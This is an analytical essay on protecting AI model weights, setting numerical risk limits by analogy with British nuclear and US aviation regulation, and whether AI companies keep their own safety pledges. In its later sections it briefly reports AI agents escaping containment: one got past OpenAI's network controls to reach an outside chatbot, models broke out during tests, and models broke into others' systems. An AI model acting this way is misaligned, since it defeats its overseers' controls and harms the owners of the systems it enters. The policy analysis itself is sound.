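Protecting a model's weights may achieve very little if anyone can soon download a model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, preventing all theft of a model's weights would delay the spread of its abilities by only about four months, which is less time than some of the defences would take to put in place.

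A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Suppose that criminals with a stolen model could do $500 million of damage a month, that the chance of theft without better security is one in four, and that an equally capable open model will appear after four months. Preventing the theft would then be worth about $500 million (a quarter of $2 billion). That is much less than the $3 billion or so it would be worth if no open model appeared for two years, but it would still pay for a lot of security. Defenders could also use the four months to find and fix the software flaws that the model is good at exploiting.

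The gap may be wider for the strongest models, because developers keep some of them for internal use and comparisons of published models leave them out. An average gap is also a poor guide to any particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, where open models might lag by a year or not at all. Even a short lead could matter a lot for a system that can do AI research, because its owner could spend those months building the next one. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for such systems.

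How far open models lag behind also depends partly on security. Chinese companies have trained their models on the outputs of American models, and stolen research methods would help them too. If American companies protected their accounts and methods better, open models might fall further behind. But a developer with good methods of its own can catch up without stealing anything, and other companies' security can't stop it from releasing its model openly.

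The objection is strongest for an ordinary commercial model whose abilities are close to those of an open one. SL5, and perhaps SL4, would be a waste of money for such a model. The objection does not apply to containment, because an agent that breaks into a hospital does the same damage whether or not someone else has published a similar model. It does not apply to sabotage either, because a spy who secretly altered a model that banks and ministries rely on could do great harm even if the original weights were free to download.

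This objection is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that strong security would slow companies down. If a four-month lead is not worth protecting from thieves, losing two and a half months to better security should matter little. A company that thinks losing two and a half months to a rival would be a disaster should worry even more about a spy handing that rival a finished model.

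## Whether acceptable risk can be put in numbers

How much security a developer needs depends partly on how large a risk of theft people are willing to accept. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation set numerical limits on acceptable risk. If a government could do the same for AI, developers would know what they had to achieve, and outsiders could check whether they had.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

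The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors pairs of figures for judging a site. The newest are in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (draft, July 2026). A risk above the higher figure is unacceptable. If a risk is below the lower figure, inspectors should not ask for further improvements, because their time is better used elsewhere.

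| What the regulator counts | Unacceptable above | No further demands below |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chance of dying from radiation released in accidents (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| The chance of accidents at a site killing 100 or more people, immediately or eventually (UK) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Not given |

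According to Ziosi and colleagues, the aviation figure comes from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. They also give ONR's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as "per plant-year", which a reader could mistake for a limit on deaths at each plant. In ONR's own text, the figures are for the risk to one person, who may work on the site or live near it.

ONR needs the separate limit for large accidents because a risk can be tiny for each person and still be unacceptable for a town. Suppose 100,000 people live near a reactor that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 of them. Each resident's yearly chance of dying is only 1 in a million, which is low enough that inspectors would not intervene. But the chance of a large accident is ten times ONR's limit.

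The aviation limit applies to each hour of flight, so the total risk grows with traffic. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year (an illustrative figure) and only just met the limit, one such failure would occur about every 20 years. If they flew twice as many hours, one would occur about every ten years. A limit for AI could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If it applied to each model, the total risk would rise as companies released more models.

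ONR's accident figures are not legal limits. A site above the higher figure may keep operating if its owner shows that it cannot reasonably reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that some sites, such as stores with a large amount of dangerous material, cannot be made safe just by shutting them down. AI companies could rarely make this argument, since they can usually switch a model off.

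### As low as reasonably practicable

Most nuclear work falls between ONR's two figures. ONR calls a risk in this middle band "tolerable", by which it means that people are willing to live with the risk for the sake of some benefit, provided somebody is controlling it properly. It reserves "acceptable" for a risk that people would take as it stands. (ISO/IEC's guide, by contrast, treats the two words as equivalent.)

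British law requires a nuclear operator to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. No court has defined "gross" exactly. For high risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from a factor of ten, which a witness suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor.

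Suppose that a new valve would lower the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 people from 5 in a million to 1 in a million. Over 50 years, it would prevent 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £40,000. With a factor of ten, the operator would have to install it at any price up to £400,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

The operator also has to start from established good practice and then ask what more it could do. Good practice improves with technology and experience, so an operator cannot assume a 30-year-old design is still good enough. It also cannot refuse a measure simply by saying it has no money.

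Under a similar duty, an AI company would have to add cheap safeguards even if its risk was already below the upper limit. The argument would probably be about time. A developer could say that a three-month delay would make it lose its commercial lead over a rival, and that this was a gross sacrifice. Somebody would then have to decide whether the public should care about that loss.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

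Analysts estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of its safety systems with models of how radiation would spread. AI companies can test a model's capabilities far more reliably than they can predict who will misuse it, so they mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk estimates.

Similarly, ONR lets nuclear inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself when it is large or when they know too little about the risk. For example, an inspector can insist on thick walls around a dangerous substance without knowing the exact chance of an explosion.

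Some AI companies have put numbers into their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues cite the developer Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks. It later dropped this measure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

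Other companies rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which two honest teams could interpret differently. xAI goes partway towards a risk threshold by defining a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but this definition covers only the severity of the harm, not its likelihood.

The research group SaferAI examined whether twelve companies had defined the risk they would tolerate, and gave every company less than 25 per cent on this point (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores involve some subjective judgement and cover only what companies wrote down, so a company may have a clearer internal limit than its framework suggests.

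Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk limit still chooses one in practice when it picks its safeguards, and that outsiders find it hard to question that choice. A stated limit also makes it obvious when the company relaxes it.

### How small increases add up

A company can avoid estimating the total risk by estimating only how much its new model adds. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each will accept a model up to 25 per cent riskier than its rival's latest. The first model has a 10 in a million chance of causing a disaster each year.

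| Release | Yearly risk from the newest model | Increase over the rival's latest model | Increase over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 in a million | – | – |
| 1st successor | 12.5 in a million | 25% | 25% |
| 2nd successor | 15.6 in a million | 25% | 56% |
| 4th successor | 24.4 in a million | 25% | 144% |
| 6th successor | 38.1 in a million | 25% | 281% |
| 10th successor | 93.1 in a million | 25% | 831% |

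After ten releases, the newest model is more than nine times as risky as the first, although neither company ever broke its rule. If each company released a model every four months, the ten releases would take less than two years. Any older models still available add to the total risk.

A fixed baseline would stop the increase early. If the companies had to stay within 25 per cent of the first model's risk, they could not release the second successor. With an absolute limit of 20 in a million, they would have to stop at the fourth.

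A company has some reason to compare its model with its rivals' models, because withholding a dangerous model may not make anyone much safer if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But a rival can use the same reasoning to justify selling its own model, even though the two companies together could have kept both off the market.

Other industries use comparisons more safely. According to Ziosi and colleagues, European transport rules include the principle that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. A 25 per cent increase would fail that test. ONR expects a new reactor design to be no less safe than comparable reactors already running or under construction anywhere in the world, but it also judges the design against its absolute figures. Such comparisons raise standards when each generation is safer than the last, but comparing a new AI model with the latest one can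 lower them, because models are becoming more capable of causing harm.

Even a rule against any increase in risk might fail in AI if the tests were poor. A company whose tests cannot detect a 25 per cent rise might honestly report no change ten times in a row while the risk kept rising.

### From a limit to a level of security

An absolute limit could, in principle, show how well a company needs to protect its models. Suppose that society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that stolen model weights lead to an event with mass casualties. (ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people at a nuclear site is ten times stricter.) The yearly chance of such an event is the chance of a theft multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to the event, so:

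$$\text{highest tolerable chance of theft} = \frac{\text{tolerable chance of the event}}{\text{chance that a theft leads to the event}}$$

The chance of theft must stay below 1 per cent a year if one theft in a hundred leads to a mass-casualty event, and below 0.1 per cent a year if one in ten does.

| Chance that a theft leads to a mass-casualty event | Highest tolerable chance of theft per year |
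|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.02% |

These limits apply to all companies combined. If five companies had equally dangerous models and a theft had a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, each company would have to keep its own chance of theft below about 0.2 per cent a year.

The chance that a theft leads to a disaster is extremely hard to estimate. It depends on who the thief is, whether the model gives a terrorist help he couldn't get elsewhere, and how well hospitals and other defenders respond. Reasonable estimates might range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and this uncertainty outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose a company spends heavily to cut its yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, the company's risk was already a fifth of the acceptable level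 before the spending, but if the chance is 10 per cent, its risk is still ten times the acceptable level afterwards.

Averaging the experts' answers does not help much, because the required security still depends mostly on how seriously one takes the most pessimistic expert. If three experts say 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the average is 3.7 per cent and the chance of theft must stay below about 0.27 per cent a year. If the most pessimistic expert says 30 per cent instead, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the least pessimistic says zero, the limit hardly changes.

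Estimating the figure separately for each kind of thief would help. Suppose that foreign intelligence agencies carry out nine thefts in ten and usually keep the model to themselves, so that only 0.1 per cent of their thefts lead to a disaster. Criminals carry out the rest and publish what they steal, which leads to a disaster 10 per cent of the time. Criminals would then cause more than 90 per cent of the disasters. On these invented figures, a company that cared only about mass casualties should worry about criminals first. A government worried about another state's military power would have different priorities.

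In the same calculation, measures other than better security at AI companies can also lower the risk. If stronger checks on orders of dangerous materials cut the chance of disaster after a theft from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, this would help as much as making theft ten times less likely.

Even with a reliable limit of 1 per cent, a company could not work out which of RAND's security levels it needs, because RAND did not give a yearly chance of theft for any of them. Such figures would be hard to produce because a thief, unlike a failing pump, can choose the worst moment, look for the weakest defence and change his plan when the company repairs it.

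ONR does not use its numerical framework for security because, it says, attacks planned by an "intelligent adversary" are not suited to numerical estimates in the way that many accidents are. Instead, it considers the government's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable a target is, the material involved, and how much harm an attack could cause. RAND's levels similarly match a company's defences to the attackers it wants to stop. A government could therefore require protection against criminal gangs for one model and against foreign intelligence agencies for another without setting an acceptable yearly chance of theft.

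That would still be a decision about risk, and the calculation could inform it. For example, officials could look for a level of security that would be good enough whether the chance of disaster after a theft was 1 or 10 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues mention a method of this kind, robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures. Planners use it for climate risks, but the paper notes that nobody has really tested whether it suits frontier AI.

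### Estimating the risk with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues want to estimate AI cyber risks with Bayesian networks. To build one of these diagrams, researchers start with a harm, such as a successful phishing attack (a fake message that tricks somebody into revealing a password), and break it into parts they can measure. They draw an arrow from each part to whatever it influences, then estimate how likely each part is, given the parts that influence it.

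Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. Employees fall for 12 per cent of expert messages and 4 per cent of others. The network's estimate is that an attack succeeds 8 per cent of the time:

$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.5 \times 4\% = 8\%$$

If new tests raise the chance that the model writes like an expert to 90 per cent, the estimate rises to 11.2 per cent. A real network would have many more parts, and software would recalculate all of them whenever new evidence arrived.

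The numbers can come from tests of the model, attempts by specialists to misuse it, records of past attacks and expert opinion. Expert opinion can fill gaps where data are scarce, and it counts for less as data accumulate. For example, if an expert thinks that 10 per cent of attacks will succeed, the researchers might give her opinion the same weight as 20 observations, two of them successes. If 10 of 180 messages then succeed in a trial, the combined estimate is 12 successes in 200, or 6 per cent.

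Researchers also have to check whether the network's predictions are accurate. For phishing, they could compare a prediction with what happened over the following months. They cannot do this for an AI-assisted pandemic, because one has never happened. They could check some of the steps that would lead to one, but errors multiply when the steps are combined. If experts could be wrong by a factor of three about each of five steps, the final estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of 243.

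The evidence can also go out of date quickly. In the extortion campaign of early 2025, a person was still heavily involved in directing the attack. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. A network based on the earlier case would have underestimated the later one.

Nuclear regulators face some of the same difficulties. ONR accepts that severe accidents are so rare that there is little experience to learn from, and that their risk can be very hard to quantify precisely. It expects operators to make cautious assumptions, support their case with several independent arguments, and check whether a small change in an assumption would make the consequences much worse. An estimate can therefore still be useful when there are few past disasters to base it on. But nuclear analysts can draw on well-understood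 physics and long records of how equipment fails, while AI analysts have to predict how criminals will use a new kind of tool.

Jackson and colleagues present a method but no finished limit. They expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions. Such a network could be useful long before anyone trusted its final figure. Two experts who disagreed about the danger of a model could use the network to find that they agreed about the model's abilities and disagreed only about how many criminals would use it. Researchers would then know what to study next.

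### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Some people would allow any AI model whose benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act would judge the largest companies' safeguards by a test of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends more loosely that policy should balance AI's benefits and its material risks, and notes that experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are.

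A good reason to count benefits is that a safety rule can hurt people by blocking a useful product. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made this argument in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), pointing out that delays to new reactors prolong the country's dependence on polluting fossil fuels. Someone who refuses to consider the benefits of AI could likewise overlook patients who would have survived with a better medicine.

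An assessor applying a benefit test first has to decide whose gains count. If customers switch to a new model from a rival's equally good one, the company may gain $3 billion in sales, but its rival loses about as much and society gains very little. The assessor should therefore exclude those sales. She should also measure benefits and risks against the same baseline. Otherwise, a company could make almost any model look good by counting all the model's benefits to users but only the danger it adds beyond that of existing models.

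The harder problem is that one group may receive the benefits while another bears the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model saves each of a billion users $20 a year, or $20 billion in total. It also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, half the benefit, so the model passes the test. Yet most users would hardly notice an extra $20, and some of the people killed might never have used the model.

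Defenders of the test can reply that societies already accept such exchanges, for example by tolerating road deaths so that people can travel faster. This is a fair point, but most people who bear the risk of roads also use them, and they can vote for the government that sets the speed limit. An AI disaster could kill people in countries that had no say in the risk and received little of the benefit. Counting the benefits in lives would not remove the objection, since the patients a new medicine saved and the victims of a disaster would be different people.

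British regulators consider more than the total. One of ONR's principles is that no individual should bear an unacceptable risk. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper on the wider British system, adds that society may want to control risks it considers unfair, even though it must generally balance safety against the benefits it would give up.

A limit on each person's risk would not be enough for AI. If a disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and its 100,000 victims could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person's yearly chance of dying in it would be only 1 in 8 million, well below ONR's lower figure. But the disaster would exceed ONR's limit on large accidents, since a 1 per cent chance is 1,000 times what ONR considers unacceptable for 100 or more deaths.

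The simple benefit test also requires no further safeguards once a model passes, but this flaw is easier to fix. Suppose a $500 million safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster, saving 500 lives a year on average. The model already passes without it, but the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would still require it. A law could combine the test with this duty by first requiring every reasonable safeguard, then allowing the model only if the remaining risk was worth taking.

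ONR also leaves these judgements to different people. When it decides whether an operator has done enough, it does not let the operator argue that its reactor is needed for "keeping the lights on". It believes it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to judge national interests of that kind. An auditor who had to weigh a possible cancer cure against a possible pandemic would have to judge much more than Britain's nuclear inspectors do.

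Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis suits safety decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to price. People who believe that no level of risk from superintelligence is acceptable would reject using it for decisions about superintelligence at all, because a large enough estimate of the benefits could justify almost any chance of extinction.

### What experts can supply and what needs a public choice

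Experts can estimate how often thieves would succeed against a given defence, how much a model would help a terrorist, and how much a safeguard would reduce the danger. They can also say how uncertain these estimates are. But a security engineer has no special knowledge of how many deaths the public should tolerate in return for better medicines, or whether one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate accidents.

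Some questions that look technical are partly about values. When three experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, for example, a government has to choose between relying on the average and preparing for the worst. Statistics can show the consequences of each choice, but how cautious to be with other people's lives is a public decision.

Britain's nuclear risk figures came from both expertise and public debate. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish its thinking on risk for discussion. HSE published a paper in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The paper compared nuclear risks with other risks that society accepts in return for benefits, according to a history published by ONR. HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, after a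 consultation that drew more than 150 responses.

This was far from a popular vote, and many of the responses came from interested parties. But HSE published its figures and gave reasons that people could dispute. It also warned that the figures could not simply be copied, because some industries' hazards are arguably easier to accept than others. A government could therefore use the British method for AI and still choose different numbers.

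Britain is now reconsidering how much nuclear risk it should tolerate. The Taskforce asked regulators for a review, and ONR consulted the public on its new draft until 18 September 2026. The draft keeps the limits for fatal accidents. For ordinary operation, inspectors would not ask for improvements if people outside a site receive a radiation dose below 0.1 millisieverts a year, up from 0.02. ONR aimed to publish the final version in December. It says in *2026 Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs)* (2026) that it will update the risk framework once a government panel of experts has reported on the tolerability of nuclear risk. After decades of practice, British officials still rely heavily on experts for a decision that is partly about values.

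Public opinion might not produce a clear number for AI either. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent said they were optimistic or excited. A legislature would have to settle such disagreements by debate and vote, as it does in other areas.

A legislature could set a numerical limit on risk without waiting for perfect estimates. It could state the chance of a mass-casualty event it would tolerate, and let specialists recommend which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Inspectors would then check the developer's defences against those attackers, which is much easier than proving that the chance of theft is below 0.1 per cent. If better evidence showed that a stolen model was more dangerous than the specialists had thought, they could recommend stronger security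 without asking the legislature to change its limit.

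## Whether companies keep to their own limits

Until a legislature sets such a limit, the public depends mostly on limits that the companies set for themselves. A company's promise to stop before its models become too dangerous proves little until its models approach that point. Its record is convincing if it stated the limit in advance, gave something up to keep it, let an outsider check, and didn't change the limit once it became restrictive. Changing the limit is the easiest failure to miss, because a company can loosen its limit before exceeding it and still say that it kept its promise.

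### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework sorted models into the company's own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its "scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

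On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes goals for its own safety work, but says these are "not hard commitments".

The change affects security against theft. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need protection close to RAND's SL4 for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this level of protection is now one of the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

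Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A company that cares about the total risk could sincerely accept this argument, but almost any developer can use it at almost any time, because there is nearly always a rival. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

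Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous work under some conditions. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* says that if Anthropic is ahead, it must delay its work until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. If it were two months ahead, it would therefore have to wait two months at most, even if its model was still dangerous.

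Karnofsky (2024) gave the main defence of such changes before Anthropic made its February change. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* compares safety frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Karnofsky expected the frameworks to be vague and thinly justified at first, and wanted critics to look at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. He later pushed for Anthropic's February change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause.

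This is a good defence of replacing a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker one of removing the duty to stop, because Anthropic's stated reasons concerned its competitors and the lack of regulation, not a discovery that stopping was unnecessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In a second post, he agrees that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

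Anthropic also weakened earlier promises shortly before they took effect. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. AI Lab Watch noted that in spring 2025, just before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it also changed the standard to no longer require protection against some insiders.

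Anthropic has continued to revise its policy since February. The changelog in the next edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is dated 2 April, and the table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can tighten or loosen a threshold, but either way an outsider has to compare several documents to know which limit applies.

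In February Anthropic said a model would cross its threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports second-hand, from the research administration organisation CASRAI, that by 10 November Anthropic had changed its share prospectus from "may imminently meet" to "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. It also cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

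In version 3.0, Anthropic's plan for this threshold included ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. The plan did not require SL4 or a pause. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the necessary safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge less than nine months before it reported reaching a threshold where the pledge might have forced it to pause.

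### Promises at other companies

Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that promised a safety framework under the Seoul commitments but had not published one by December 2025.

xAI did publish a draft, with specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model then exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August 2025 xAI published a final framework without them, Stelling and colleagues report. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but nobody could hold the company to them afterwards. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results.

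The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If several developers adopt that condition, each can cite the others as a reason not to pause first.

### How outsiders score the companies

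Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and colleagues checked the scores for consistency. A company lost marks for writing that it "may consider" a step instead of promising to take it. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall came from leaving out things other companies had already tried.

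The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts read evidence up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the companies also answered the institute's survey.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute: grade for safety framework |
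|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |

Both studies put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both found little independent control. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It found no clear sign of who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

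Neither study directly measures whether a company keeps its word. Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so a careful company with a short document could score worse than a careless company with a long one. They also scored Anthropic's policy when it still contained the pledge to pause, so its 34 per cent does not apply to the current policy. Their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came third.

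The institute's overall grade combines this question with others, such as how companies mark AI-generated images and whether they work with the military. Each of the seven experts chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns. In November its chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive signed a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, Techkoll reports. The institute had still given Anthropic the best grade, so any bias is more likely to have lowered the grades in general than to have changed the companies' order.

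The evidence in both studies predates July, when the attack on Hugging Face began and companies started halting planned work.

### OpenAI's pauses and restricted releases

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept to the clearest limit it had set in advance. Its April 2025 framework covered "Critical" capability, and in August 2026 OpenAI said Astra might have reached that level in cyber skills. It treated the capability as critical and restricted the release, reserving the strongest cyber abilities for vetted users. OpenAI thus gave up some sales because of a limit it had published before it had the model. However, OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were good enough, and it was rewriting the framework that month.

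OpenAI's pauses were more improvised. It paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). In September it halted the training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days after an agent got past its network controls. Both pauses delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do, but both began after its containment had failed. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule beforehand for when either would start or end.

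On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is better evidence than the pauses that companies keep to their own limits, because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. If its engineers had fixed the behaviour by then, the safety process worked as it should, but customers still have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

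### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. The company had planned to begin in November, but it wanted at least six more weeks to strengthen the protection of the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

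Along with the delay, Anthropic made changes that cost money. It has moved dozens of technical staff from research teams to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, Scripps News reports (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

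In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race" where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged that internal use is safe. The wait gives human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

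The difference matters because new models come out so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, 48 days later. A 60-day wait would start at the end of training, not at release, but at that pace it could easily last until the next model was ready. A 14-day wait interrupts the cycle far less. A company that adopted the 60-day wait alone would lose ground to its rivals, which is Anthropic's general reason for wanting a law. It also means that the voluntary version tests only the less disruptive part of the idea.

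Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as a risk to investors, in its prospectus on 26 October. That weakens the claim that November brought a new sacrifice. But it also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and the post accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something.

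Anthropic also keeps a public record of its safety goals. In February it announced the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It met the goal early, on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, and the goal never required it to give up a model or a sale.

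### Which restraints still hold

| Restraint | What prompted it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Over after two weeks |
| OpenAI's halt to training and testing, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI still reserved such abilities for vetted experts in November |
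| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's training delay | Protection of weights, and alignment | In force until January, and perhaps longer |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Safety measures lagging behind development | In force when Amodei announced it on 30 November |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fear of full recursive self-improvement | A trial |

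People who trust the companies can use this list to show that developers are able to stop. In February an Anthropic executive argued that one-sided commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a major training run for six weeks without waiting for its competitors, so it was evidently able to stop alone for at least that long.

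Critics can reply that most of these steps followed a summer in which several companies' models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's two pauses did. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's announcement also came after its own models had broken out during tests, which had led it to suspend some cyber evaluations and pause its riskier training environments. But companies have not always waited for harm before acting. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei believes it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 before releasing it.

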